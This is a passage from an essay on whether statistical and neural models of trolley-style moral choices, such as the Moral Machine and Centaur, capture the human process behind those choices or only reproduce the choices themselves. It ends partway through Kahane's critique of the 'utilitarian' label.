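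The normal distribution is an assumption too. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, suspected that Kim and colleagues had chosen their distributions mainly for practicality. Sivill refitted their model to data from a German driving-simulator study completed by 201 people, and it predicted 82% of held-out choices. Looser assumptions about how far people differ from their group improved the predictions, so the estimated weights depend partly on the modeller's assumptions. Accuracy was highest, at 85.5%, when the model also used participants' ratings of general statements, such as that protecting oneself should come before protecting others. People's stated principles therefore seem to carry some information that their group's choices do not, although the gain varied a lot between parts of the data.

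### One equation for several processes

Kim and colleagues claim that their model shows more than what people weigh. They write that it describes well "how the human mind processes moral dilemmas", and they support this with response times. They took 22,451 decisions by 1,727 Americans, dropped any that took longer than two minutes, and calculated how far the model's probability was from 50% in each case. People took longer to decide when the probability was closer to 50%.

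This is better evidence than another accuracy score, because nobody had fitted the model to response times. But the formula doesn't include time. The prediction depends on an added assumption that close calls take longer, which would also hold for many other processes. For example, someone who looks for a child first, and counts the characters only if there is none, never adds up values. They would still be slow when neither side had a child, and the model's two sums are often close in those cases.

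A weighted sum can reproduce the choices of a person who does no adding. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) models a task in which people judge which of two products is better from the approval or disapproval of four experts. One strategy is to weigh all four opinions and add them. Another, a well-known shortcut called take-the-best, is to ask the most reliable expert and ignore the rest unless that expert rates both products the same. The researchers' code uses the same equation for both strategies and changes only the weights, which are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for adding and 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for take-the-best. Because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 is 0.875, which is less than 1, the other three experts can never outvote the first, and the sum always favours the product that the shortcut would pick.

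Choices can rule out some processes. If the best expert approves one product and the other three approve its rival, someone using take-the-best picks the first product (1 against 0.875), while someone using the adding strategy picks the second (2.1 against 0.9). A person who regularly picks the second is therefore not using take-the-best. But the best formulas that Binz and colleagues found were between the two strategies, with an adjustable amount of extra weight on the top expert. Such a formula would fit someone who always weighs the experts that way, but it might also fit someone who uses take-the-best on some trials and adds on others.

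The model's randomness could reflect either variation in each participant's own choices or differences between participants. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* cites a proof by the economist Daniel McFadden that the logistic rule follows if individuals vary around a shared utility in a particular way. The 69% may therefore reflect disagreement among participants rather than any one participant's leaning towards the girl. If each participant sees each case only once, the choices alone are not enough to distinguish these two explanations.

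### Predicting people whose process is known

With real participants, nobody knows the true process behind their choices, so nobody can check whether a successful model has found it. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, avoided this problem by simulating participants who followed Kim and colleagues' formula. Each participant received a set of weights, faced thirteen randomly generated scenarios and chose by the logistic rule. The researchers drew weights for 3,000 participants from a normal distribution based roughly on Kim and colleagues' estimates for Denmark, and for 3,000 more from each of five skewed distributions with the same averages and covariances.

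The researchers compared how well three models predicted the choices. The first was a Bayesian model like Kim and colleagues', which was given the group's exact averages and covariances but always assumed a normal distribution. The second estimated each person's weights from that person's eight training answers alone. The third was a deep neural network that predicted choices from the 24 numbers describing a scenario, without estimating anyone's weights. The researchers trained the network on up to 2,000 participants and tested all three models on people who were not in its training data.

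On the skewed populations, the network predicted best, followed by the Bayesian model, which beat the person-by-person model on every population. The person-by-person model correctly assumed that each participant adds up weighted features and applies the logistic rule, but this did not make up for having only eight answers to learn from. The network had no such formula built in, but it predicted better because it had learned from thousands of other people.

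Wiedeman and colleagues also tried to teach the network about individuals by training it briefly on eight answers from the person whose choices it was about to predict. This made no significant difference, so they dropped the step and concluded that the network's predictions rested purely on observations of the group. The network had learned how often people in this population choose each option.

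A group pattern need not follow the formula that each member follows. If two participants in one scenario have utility differences of 4 and −1, they swerve with probabilities of 98% and 27%, which average 63%. Putting their average utility difference, 1.5, into the formula gives 82%. A model that predicts 63% is therefore correct about the pair's average but doesn't give either participant's probability. The shape of the distribution also matters to a model of the group for this reason, even when the averages stay fixed.

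The simulation shows that a model can predict choices well, and better than its rivals, without recovering the process that generated them, even when that process is very simple. It is not evidence about real people, whose choices may not come from a weighted sum at all. Wiedeman and colleagues also did not look inside the network, which may have formed something like the population's typical weights in its middle layers.

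### Scientific regret minimization

A researcher can use a network that predicts well but explains little to correct a less accurate formula that is easy to read. Agrawal and colleagues call their method for doing this scientific regret minimization. "Regret," a term from machine learning, here means the errors that the formula could have avoided.

The researcher first trains a large network on the choices, to find out how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and fits a simple formula to the same data. The researcher then lists the dilemmas on which their predictions differ most, looks for a feature those dilemmas share, adds it to the formula and refits. The researcher repeats this with a new list each time until the formula predicts about as well as the network.

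It may seem odd to compare the formula with a network when the data themselves are available. The reason is noise. Let f(x) be the true share of people who would choose one option in dilemma x, let y = f(x) + ε be the share observed, where ε is random error with variance σ², and let g(x) be the formula's prediction. The average squared gap between the data and the formula is then

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

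The first term on the right is the formula's real error and the second is noise. If 100 people answer a dilemma in which the true share is 30%, chance alone typically moves the result by four or five percentage points. Across a very large number of dilemmas, chance will move a few results by much more, so a researcher who starts with the largest gaps will end up studying noise.

Now replace the data with the network's prediction, f̂(x):

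E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²].

The two extra terms depend on the network's errors, which shrink as the dataset grows, while the noise in any single dilemma with few answers does not. Once the extra terms together are smaller than σ², the gaps between formula and network are the better guide to the formula's errors. Nobody can directly observe when this happens, so Agrawal and colleagues trusted the network once it predicted better than the formula.

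One of their examples sets an old woman and a pregnant woman, crossing illegally, against a dog and a cat crossing legally. Only 5.1% of 924 participants let the women die, 54 points below the formula's prediction of 59.1%. But the network predicted 25.8%, and the share in twelve similar dilemmas was between 14.7% and 35.8%. So the formula was wrong, but by something like 33 points rather than 54.

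The starting formula, called the hybrid model, had 20 weights for the characters and two penalties, one for a side that the car had to swerve to save and one for a side that was crossing illegally. On the 15.2 million decisions, the character weights alone reached 71.9% accuracy, the penalties alone 63.0%, and the hybrid 75.6%. The network, with over 3,000 parameters, was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the hybrid, a difference of about 180,000 decisions.

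The largest disagreements tended to arise when a person was crossing illegally, a pet was crossing legally, and the car had to swerve to spare the person. Most participants spared the person, but the hybrid model often predicted the opposite because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. Another cluster of errors led them to add a principle that favours the young over the old. Both principles were among the six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built in, so Agrawal and colleagues added the other four as well. After three further rounds of corrections, the formula predicted choices as well as the network did.

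Searching a large dataset for patterns turns up some false ones, so the team registered predictions in advance and retested three findings in experiments with 2,086 people recruited online.

First, participants did not extend their preference for humans over animals to criminals. In the retest, when a car would hit either a person or a dog, people saved a criminal between 11% and 28% less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or another adult man. All eighteen comparisons were statistically significant.

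Another was the leniency towards groups made up only of children. If people simply add up values, adding a woman to each side should not change the choice between a girl and an old woman, because the two additions cancel out. The team predicted that the extra woman would count against the young side only when that side was crossing illegally. It found three of the four differences it predicted, and no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where it expected none.

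The last finding involved streets without a crossing signal. When the car was heading for a woman rather than a man, or an athlete rather than a large person, participants treated the crossing as halfway between legal and illegal. When it was heading for the man or the large person, they treated the crossing almost as if it were illegal. All eight predictions held up.

Researchers have since used the method outside morality. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a study of 82.8 million moves in a board game that used a network to find systematic failures in a model of how players plan ahead. The work on expert ratings automated the procedure and used Centaur instead of a purpose-built network.

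### Mental steps or summaries of behaviour

Agrawal and colleagues' principles read like thoughts a person might have, such as that humans come before animals or that children are less to blame. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, an earlier version of the work, suggests that participants construct these contrasts from the characters they see and then take them into account. This is plausible for the contrast between humans and animals, which anyone would notice at a glance. The retests show that the patterns are real, but they collected more choices of the same kind, so they confirm what people do without testing this explanation. To explain choices made when the signal is missing, the researchers conjecture that participants are motivated to save some characters and interpret the ambiguity to suit. The choices don't distinguish this from a simple habit of penalising low-valued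 characters whenever there is any excuse.

The final formula is hard to read as a list of thoughts, because it has more than 180 weights and nobody consults that many before clicking on a picture. One of them applies to adults and old people crossing illegally in front of the car when the other side is young. So many small corrections may even be a sign that people don't decide by adding up weights. Someone who thinks "people before pets, unless they're criminals" follows one short rule, but a weighted sum needs several extra terms to reproduce it. Agrawal and colleagues accept that the form they assumed may be incorrect and that psychologists may need a systematic way to look for a better one.

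Single weights can also mislead. In the final formula a man has a weight of 0.339, a dog 0.333 and a large man 0.165. Read as the values people place on lives, these would make a dog matter about as much as a man and twice as much as a large man, which participants' choices do not show. When humans face animals, a separate weight of 1.034 favours the human side, so the formula captures the preference for people outside the characters' own weights. Further terms adjust the result for the signal and the car's position. Hoffman's warning applies here too, because what a weight means depends on what else is in the equation.

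The modest view holds up better for the effect of changing a scenario than for a single coefficient. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on Moral Machine decisions. The model had two layers and about 104,000 parameters, and its accuracy was 77.1% on cases not used in training. To find out what drove its answers, they generated 20,000 artificial scenarios and measured how each character's presence changed the predicted choice. A pregnant woman raised a side's chance of survival by 12 percentage points, a baby in a stroller by 11, a girl by 9 and a boy by 8, while a criminal lowered it by 10. Agrawal and colleagues' formula gives its four highest character weights to the same four characters and its lowest to the criminal.

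The two models have little in common internally. The formula adds everything in one step. Goel and colleagues found that the transformer separates criminals from other people mainly in its first layer and humans from animals mainly in its second. Their measure, based on how attention inside the network varies with its preferences, is fairly indirect. Still, nobody has a reason to think that people judge criminality first and species second, and the formula, which fits about equally well, has no such order. The modest view predicts that models can capture the same things that matter to people while using different steps, as these two do.

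The weights fitted to people's moral choices reflect something about what people care about, at least at a coarse level. On its slightly smaller set of decisions, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* reports 73.2% accuracy for a model that fits a separate weight to each character and 57.1% for one that weighs every character equally. The comparison with equal weights matters because a model can predict well without the right weights. In a classic example from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, a formula that gave equal weight to graduate applicants' test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with teachers' later ratings of them, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgments. Weights fitted to half the data predicted the ratings in the other half less well than equal weights did.

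### Values under time pressure

The Moral Machine sets no time limit on choices. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) put people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of the fog, one in each lane, and the driver had to choose which to hit. The seventeen obstacles included objects, animals, adults, children and groups, and an empty lane served as a control. Drivers had four seconds to choose in one set of trials and one second in another. After excluding four of the 105 participants, the researchers had 909 trials at each time limit.

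They compared three logistic models. The most detailed had a separate parameter for each of the 153 possible pairs, so it could represent preferences that no single scale of values would allow, such as favouring a goat over a boar, the boar over a deer, and the deer over the goat. The second gave each obstacle one number, its value of life. When people had four seconds to choose, a boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12. That difference of 0.64 gives a 65.5% chance of saving the boy over the man. The third gave one number to each category, such as animals or people.

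The one-number-per-obstacle model predicted 91.6% of choices in the four-second trials, and the category model predicted 91.2%. The pairwise model, which had too many parameters for so little data, predicted 89.3%. These scores are higher than any on the Moral Machine mainly because the choices were easier, as few people hesitate between a person and an object. The formula could be wrong on close cases. It predicted that drivers would hit the man in 42% of direct choices between a man and a woman, but they hit him in four out of five, although five cases are too few to prove much.

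With one second to choose, accuracy fell to 80.8% and the range of the fitted values shrank by half. Drivers also made more mistakes. When one lane was empty, they hit the obstacle in the other lane in 12.0% of trials, against 2.8% with more time. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether hurried drivers' values had become less clear-cut, with less difference between a person and an object, or whether mistakes explained the whole effect.

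A rough calculation suggests that mistakes could explain most of it. Suppose a driver always means to save the person but presses the wrong key 2.8% of the time. Fitting the logistic rule to those choices gives a difference of ln(0.972/0.028) = 3.5 between the person and the object. If the driver presses the wrong key 12% of the time, the difference is only ln(0.88/0.12) = 2.0. The fitted difference has dropped by 44%, although the driver's values haven't changed. A larger fitted difference can therefore reflect either stronger preferences or fewer mistakes, as with the doubled weights earlier.

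Time pressure also affected how drivers chose between similar obstacles. With four seconds to decide, they tended to stay in their lane, but with one second this tendency disappeared. A researcher can fit a second set of numbers for hurried choices, but the formula doesn't explain why the numbers should change. Sivill extends this criticism to the standard model in general, which treats a decision as a fixed combination of preferences, and recommends models in which a preference builds up while a person deliberates. This is consistent with the view of Sütfeld and colleagues, who thought models that replicate the underlying cognitive processes were still out of reach and offered theirs as an approximation for a narrow set of situations.

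The modest view assumes that people's weights are reasonably stable. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested this by asking the same people in more than one session who should receive a kidney. Models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, so some participants may have changed how they decided between sessions. A model fitted to one session may therefore describe what a person weighed that day but poorly predict what they will weigh the next time.

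## The view that prediction is no evidence of a shared process

People who hold the modest view leave open how humans reach their answers. Stricter critics think that even accurate predictions from a model are no evidence about that process. This is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that accurate predictions don't prove a shared process, which almost nobody disputes. Most of the critics' arguments establish the weaker claim, but it is less clear that any establishes the stronger one.

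### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour of typing. A machine stores these conversations, and whenever a judge types a sentence, it finds one that begins the same way as the current conversation and types the next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

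Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how a system produces it. One imaginary counterexample is enough to support that conclusion, because Block was attacking the definition of intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly. The counterexample does not show that behaviour is poor evidence about systems people can actually build. Suppose a moral interview has thirty questions, each chosen from a list of twenty. There are 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, possible interviews, far more than any computer could store. A model that did well in whichever interview it was given would have to work out its answers somehow.

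A lookup table for the Moral Machine's 26 million designed cases would need only one number per case and would fit on a phone, but the site did not collect enough data to fill it. Roughly 37 million of its decisions concerned those cases, or 1.4 per case, so even if each case had been equally likely to be shown, about a quarter would have no answers. A model that predicts held-out decisions well must therefore be generalising from similar cases. That rules out Block's lookup-table machine but leaves many other ways of getting from a case to an answer.

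### Different steps to the same answer

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn supplied the usual terms for this problem in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same mapping from inputs to outputs, which is a function match. They are strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm, using the same basic operations. Strong equivalence is a demanding form of process match.

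*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point using sorting. To sort a row of ten numbered cards, bubble sort in its simplest form goes along the row repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It makes 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 comparisons whatever order the cards start in. Insertion sort takes each card in turn and moves it back until it meets a lower one. It makes only 9 comparisons if the cards are already in order, and 45 if they start in reverse. The two methods always produce the same row of cards but take different steps, so they are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

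The two methods produce the same sorted cards but take different amounts of time, so an observer could tell them apart by timing them. Pylyshyn accepted timing as evidence of strong equivalence, so the distinction between weak and strong equivalence doesn't make mental processes unknowable.

Matching answers alone don't even establish that the model and people compute the same function, because, as van Rooij and colleagues point out, infinitely many functions agree with any finite set of observations. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes how Patricia Rich and colleagues showed that inferring the process behind behaviour is intractable even with complete and error-free observations. Intractable problems can have easy instances, however, and one good experiment may be enough to decide between two particular theories of how people judge the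 footbridge case.

### What a good fit leaves out

In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that when a theory with adjustable parameters fits the data, the fit means little unless one also knows how many other results the theory could have fitted, how firmly the data rule out the results it could not have fitted, and whether any of those were plausible. They could find no theory in psychology that had been supported mainly by good fits and had led to demonstrable progress.

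The driving-simulator study shows why a model's flexibility matters. If drivers' preferences had been circular (sparing A over B, B over C, and C over A), the model with one value of life per obstacle would have failed, so its success is evidence that they weren't. The pairwise model could have fitted circular preferences as easily as a consistent ranking. Agrawal and colleagues' network was even more flexible, and would have learned a preference for dogs over children if Moral Machine visitors had shown one.

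Testing on held-out data answers only the part of this objection that concerns memorisation. If visitors had consistently preferred dogs, they would have done so in the held-out cases too, and the network would have scored just as well. A high score therefore shows that there was a pattern and that the network found it. Roberts and Pashler accepted that a fit can be strong evidence if the researcher shows more than the fit itself, and a rigid theory that passes a test it could easily have failed meets their standard.

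### The case against Centaur

Most recent versions of the argument are about Centaur, the language model that Binz and colleagues trained on ten million choices from psychological experiments. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) praise the dataset but object that nobody had put the model through severe tests. Psychologists usually test a theory on particular effects, such as the difference between people's judgments of the switch and footbridge cases, and a model can score well on average without reproducing one of these effects.

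Suppose that in one dilemma out of ten, the answer depends on whether the victim's death is the means of saving the others. A network that does not use this feature assigns a probability of 0.50 to the answers people chose in those dilemmas and 0.75 in the rest. A theory built around the feature assigns 0.80 in those dilemmas and 0.70 in the rest. The network has the lower average loss, 0.328 against 0.343, although it misses the one effect that the researchers wanted to explain.

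Bowers and colleagues also object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions therefore make it behave in wildly implausible ways. Memory is the clearest case, because people can hold only about three or four items in working memory, while Centaur has access to the whole transcript of a session, up to about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Centaur can learn to predict the errors that people sometimes make because they forget, but it does not make those errors for the same reason.

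Their last objection is that psychologists would learn little even if Centaur behaved like a person under every such test. If it reproduced the footbridge gap exactly, psychologists would still have to find out whether the physical push or the use of a person as a means caused it, and they would have two systems to investigate instead of one. Van Rooij and Guest make a similar complaint about AI systems in general, which they call decoys, and warn against treating them as theories.

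Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think Centaur leads away from a theory of cognition and towards a model of behaviour with no cognition in it. Their title comes from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's put-down for ideas too vague to be false. Several of the researchers work on cognitive architectures, which are computer models that specify particular mechanisms for memory, learning and choice. These mechanisms rule out some results. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or better memory for longer lists of words. Orr and colleagues believe that Centaur could reproduce either pattern if the data contained it. They also argue that if Centaur's predictions had been no better than chance, the fault might have been in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the transformer design or any of 70 billion parameters, so the failure would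 not have counted against any theory of the mind.

Roberts and Pashler's point about flexibility is right about the training method, but it applies less well to the trained model, whose predictions can fail. In four economic games, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy, but those of an artificial agent with matched statistics with only 35%. Someone could presumably train another copy to predict the agent, though, and that copy's success would not be evidence about people.

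Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. But Binz and colleagues fitted only the small adapters they added to the model, which have about ten parameters per choice. Their tests on new participants also make simple memorisation an unlikely explanation for Centaur's predictions.

A better objection is that Centaur and the participants did not do the same task. In one experiment, people watched for colours on a screen and pressed a key for one of them as fast as they could. Centaur read sentences about colours and key presses, and any response time it gave was also predicted text. Orr and colleagues propose giving people the written version to see whether they respond the same way. The Moral Machine has the same problem, since its visitors saw pictures and a language model gets a description.

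### Scoring a model on more than its answers

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* uses the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake these critics have in mind. People commit it when they see a machine match human performance and explain the machine's performance with the theory that explains ours. To avoid this, the paper scores a model on the three dimensions of the Minimal Cognitive Grid. The functional/structural ratio compares how much of the human mechanism a model only imitates with how much it implements, according to an accepted theory of the task. Generality is the range of abilities the model covers. Performance match measures how close the model comes to people in accuracy, kinds of error and response time.

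The paper applies the grid to Centaur on the two-step task, the game of spaceships and treasure. It takes four requirements from theories of how people learn such games:

| Requirement | Weight | Does Centaur meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates its estimates after each reward | 1/3 | No |
| Works out where each first choice is likely to lead | 1/3 | No |
| Keeps information in memory between choice and reward | 1/6 | Yes |
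| Has a human-like limit on memory | 1/6 | No |

Centaur therefore gets 0.17 for structure. It gets 0.37 for generality, because it covers three of four cognitive domains but cannot see or move, and 0.96 for performance match. Structure counts for half of the total and the other two for a quarter each, so the overall score is 0.42 out of 1. Changing the weights by 30% in either direction gives a total between 0.32 and 0.51.

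These numbers are less objective than they look. The accuracy part of the performance match uses the loss of an existing psychological model, 0.58, because there is no human score to compare with. Centaur's loss was 0.51, which means it predicted people better than that model did, but the formula lowers its score for the difference. The structural scores are also debatable. Centaur fails the first requirement partly because its weights stay fixed during a session. But its internal activity changes as the transcript grows, and it might keep a running estimate in that activity. The paper infers from how Centaur was built and trained that it has no such mechanism, and doesn't look for one inside the model.

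The grid would be harder to apply to moral choice, because it needs an accepted theory of the human process and psychologists have none for moral dilemmas. A researcher who thought people felt alarm before calculating would list different requirements from one who thought they only added up values. One could then give a model a high structural score and the other give the same model a low one.

### A proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned

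van Rooij and colleagues make a more radical argument, which would apply to any model trained on behaviour. If they are right, no such model can achieve even a function match across the whole of human behaviour, so the question of a process match never comes up. They claim to have proved that learning a human-like system from examples of behaviour is intractable, meaning that the work grows out of all proportion as situations become more complex. If a task takes n² steps, a situation described by 100 bits needs 10,000. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, it needs about 10³⁰.

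They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and human behaviours. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If there are ten possible behaviours and people might show two of them, chance is 20%, and the program only has to beat that by a small margin ε. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than that. The proof also guarantees that a suitable program exists.

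The proof connects this task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, someone draws pairs from a distribution, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer. Either some short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing, and the task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could feed it the pairs and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if it kept failing, no perfect program exists. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method exists.

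The proof goes wrong when it gives the method those pairs. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, while the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a learner can exploit that structure. Chess players' moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. If we replaced "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection, the same proof would show that nobody can train a network to do this, but researchers did it in 2012.

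The objection seems decisive, because the proof's appendix requires a learner that works "regardless of the distribution", and imitating people doesn't require such a learner. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, explains that van Rooij and colleagues proved that there are some functions such systems cannot learn, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which is still unproved. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are unlearnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim the opposite, and accepts that human-like behaviour might be something no machine can learn.

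Even a repaired proof would have little bearing on the Moral Machine, because it would concern how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, whereas the Moral Machine's cases have a fixed size. The proof also assumes that people would never show some of the possible behaviours, but in most Moral Machine dilemmas some people choose each option, so either answer would count as human-like.

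### Right answers and right reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that advises against pushing the man off the footbridge might be responding to the harm and to the use of a person as a means, or repeating the usual answer to a famous puzzle. Haas and colleagues call the risk of mistaking imitated reasoning for real reasoning the facsimile problem, and they recommend tests designed to expose imitation.

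A model could be competent in this sense without matching the human process, because it could respond to all the right considerations through steps that no person takes. The two goals can even conflict. Moral Machine participants were less willing to save a large man than other men, so a faithful copy of their thinking would have to give weight to body size, which a morally competent model should ignore.

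### What the critics' arguments leave standing

Defenders of predictive models can reply that scientists judge every theory partly by its predictions, even theories with detailed mechanisms. A proposed mechanism that fails to predict what people do is no better supported than a network that predicts it. Orr and colleagues agree that prediction matters and deny only that it is all that matters.

Predictive models can also help researchers find better theories. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of experimental participants to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and lets chemists try out ideas quickly. In the work on expert ratings, Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find and correct errors in a readable formula, which is their best answer to the charge that Centaur teaches psychologists nothing. This is a good defence of building Centaur, but it doesn't support the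 claim that Centaur and people share a process, since researchers can use a network to find a formula's errors however differently the network works from a human mind.

A different reply to the complaint about missing human limits is that every model leaves something out. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one, and accepts that a full replica is unattainable. A model that computes a weighted sum of lives has no memory limit either, and nobody rejects it for that. Whether an omission matters depends on what the model is claimed to explain, so unlimited memory is harmless in a model of what people weigh but a serious flaw in a model of how they keep track of a long dilemma.

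Good prediction can be evidence of a shared process without proving it. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose that, before testing a model, we give it a 5% chance of sharing both people's function and their process, a 15% chance of sharing the function but using different steps, and an 80% chance of sharing neither. Suppose also that the model has a 90% chance of doing well on a broad test if it shares the function, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If it does well, Bayes' rule changes the three chances to 11%, 32% and 57%.

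The result more than doubled the chance of a shared process, so it is evidence for one. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also counts behavioural fit as evidence, though it gives structure more weight. But the chance of a shared process is still a third of the chance of a shared function with different steps, as it was before the test. Both hypotheses predict the same answers, so no number of correct answers can change that ratio.

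## The view that trolley choices are a poor record of moral thinking

Even if a model reached its Moral Machine answers by exactly the same steps as visitors to the site, it would match only whatever process people use when they look at two drawings of a crash and click on one. Some psychologists and philosophers think this process has little to do with how people make other moral judgments. They object that sacrificial dilemmas are unrealistic, that researchers misread the answers, that the cases cover a small part of morality, and that the answers are a poor guide to how people act. These objections are independent, and some have much better evidence than others.

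### Three kinds of realism

Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, counted at least 136 behavioural science papers since 2000 that discussed trolley problems, 65 of which reported new experiments. They doubted that the results would generalise and distinguished three kinds of realism in experiments. An experiment has experimental realism if participants take it seriously, mundane realism if its events resemble everyday life, and psychological realism if it engages the same mental processes as the real situations it represents.

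Trolley problems do badly on seriousness and realism. When Bauman and colleagues surveyed undergraduates, 63% reported laughing at least a little at the footbridge case and 33% at the switch case, although they considered pushing the man more wrong than throwing the switch. Participants also rated trolley problems as much less realistic than short scenarios about abortion and gay marriage. They rated the realism of the Heinz dilemma, about a man who could steal a drug to save his wife, between the two. The Heinz dilemma was the standard case in moral psychology before trolley problems replaced it.

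An experiment can be artificial and still be informative. Bauman and colleagues give the example of geneticists, who study fruit flies because DNA works in much the same way in flies and people. Flies wouldn't be useful for learning about human bones. So what matters is whether sacrificial dilemmas engage the usual mental processes, and the evidence for that is thinner. People normally feel uncomfortable around those who reject their strong moral convictions. Most participants in one study found the trolley problems relatively unrealistic, and among them conviction and discomfort were unrelated. The usual relationship appeared only among the minority who found the cases more realistic. This suggests that part of a normal moral reaction is missing when people don't believe the story. But that part comes after the verdict, so the result doesn't show that people reached the verdict in an unusual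 way.

People's answers can also depend on whether they believe the sacrifice would work. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022) compared versions of a medical triage dilemma that were set in the pandemic with versions that were not. The realistic setting made no difference to people's answers, but participants chose the sacrifice more often when it seemed likely to work. A switch is a more believable way to stop a trolley from killing five people than a large man's body, and Carron and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the gap between the switch and footbridge cases. If they are right, a model that reproduced the gap perfectly would reflect people's doubts about whether the sacrifice would work as well as their moral views.

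Bauman and colleagues recommend that psychologists keep using dilemmas but replace runaway trolleys with settings where people really face the same trade-offs, such as product safety or the allocation of scarce medical resources. In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) based a set of such dilemmas on historical events. In one, the head of the French biomedicine agency in 2007 must decide whether to adopt a new criterion of death. The change would provide many more organs for transplant, but doctors would occasionally stop trying to revive a patient who could have lived. The 789 participants in their two studies found such cases more realistic and less absurd than the usual ones, and engaged with them more.

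Körner and Deutsch also point out that the sacrificial option in a trolley problem always requires action, so a person who prefers to do nothing gives the same answer as one who objects to killing. In some of their cases, inaction is the choice that would benefit the greater number, such as refusing to pay a ransom for ten people. The Moral Machine does better than most trolley studies because its software varied whether a group dies when the car stays in its lane or when it swerves. A model can therefore estimate how much people dislike swerving separately from how much they value each character.

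### What a sacrificial choice means

Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, makes an objection that would apply even to perfectly lifelike dilemmas. The disputed label "utilitarian" comes from the theory that we should always bring about the greatest total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Psychologists call a refusal "deontological", after theories based on duties and rules. Kahane thinks that these labels project philosophical theories onto people who hold neither. The argument goes as follows:

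1. Ordinary morality contains many rules, and few of them are absolute. Most people think that lying is wrong but that one may lie to prevent a murder.
2. Ordinary morality also includes a duty to help others, and it gives weight to numbers. One needn't be a utilitarian to think it better to save five people than one.
3. In an emergency, the duty to help can therefore outweigh the rule against harming someone.
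4. A person who accepts a sacrifice may be weighing these two duties, without giving up either.
5. A utilitarian holds something much stronger: that we must always maximise well-being, that nobody's well-being counts for more than anyone else's, and that no other rule limits what we may do.
6. People who accept sacrifices mostly show no sign of holding these stronger views.
7. The ordinary weighing of duties therefore explains their choices better than utilitarian reasoning does.

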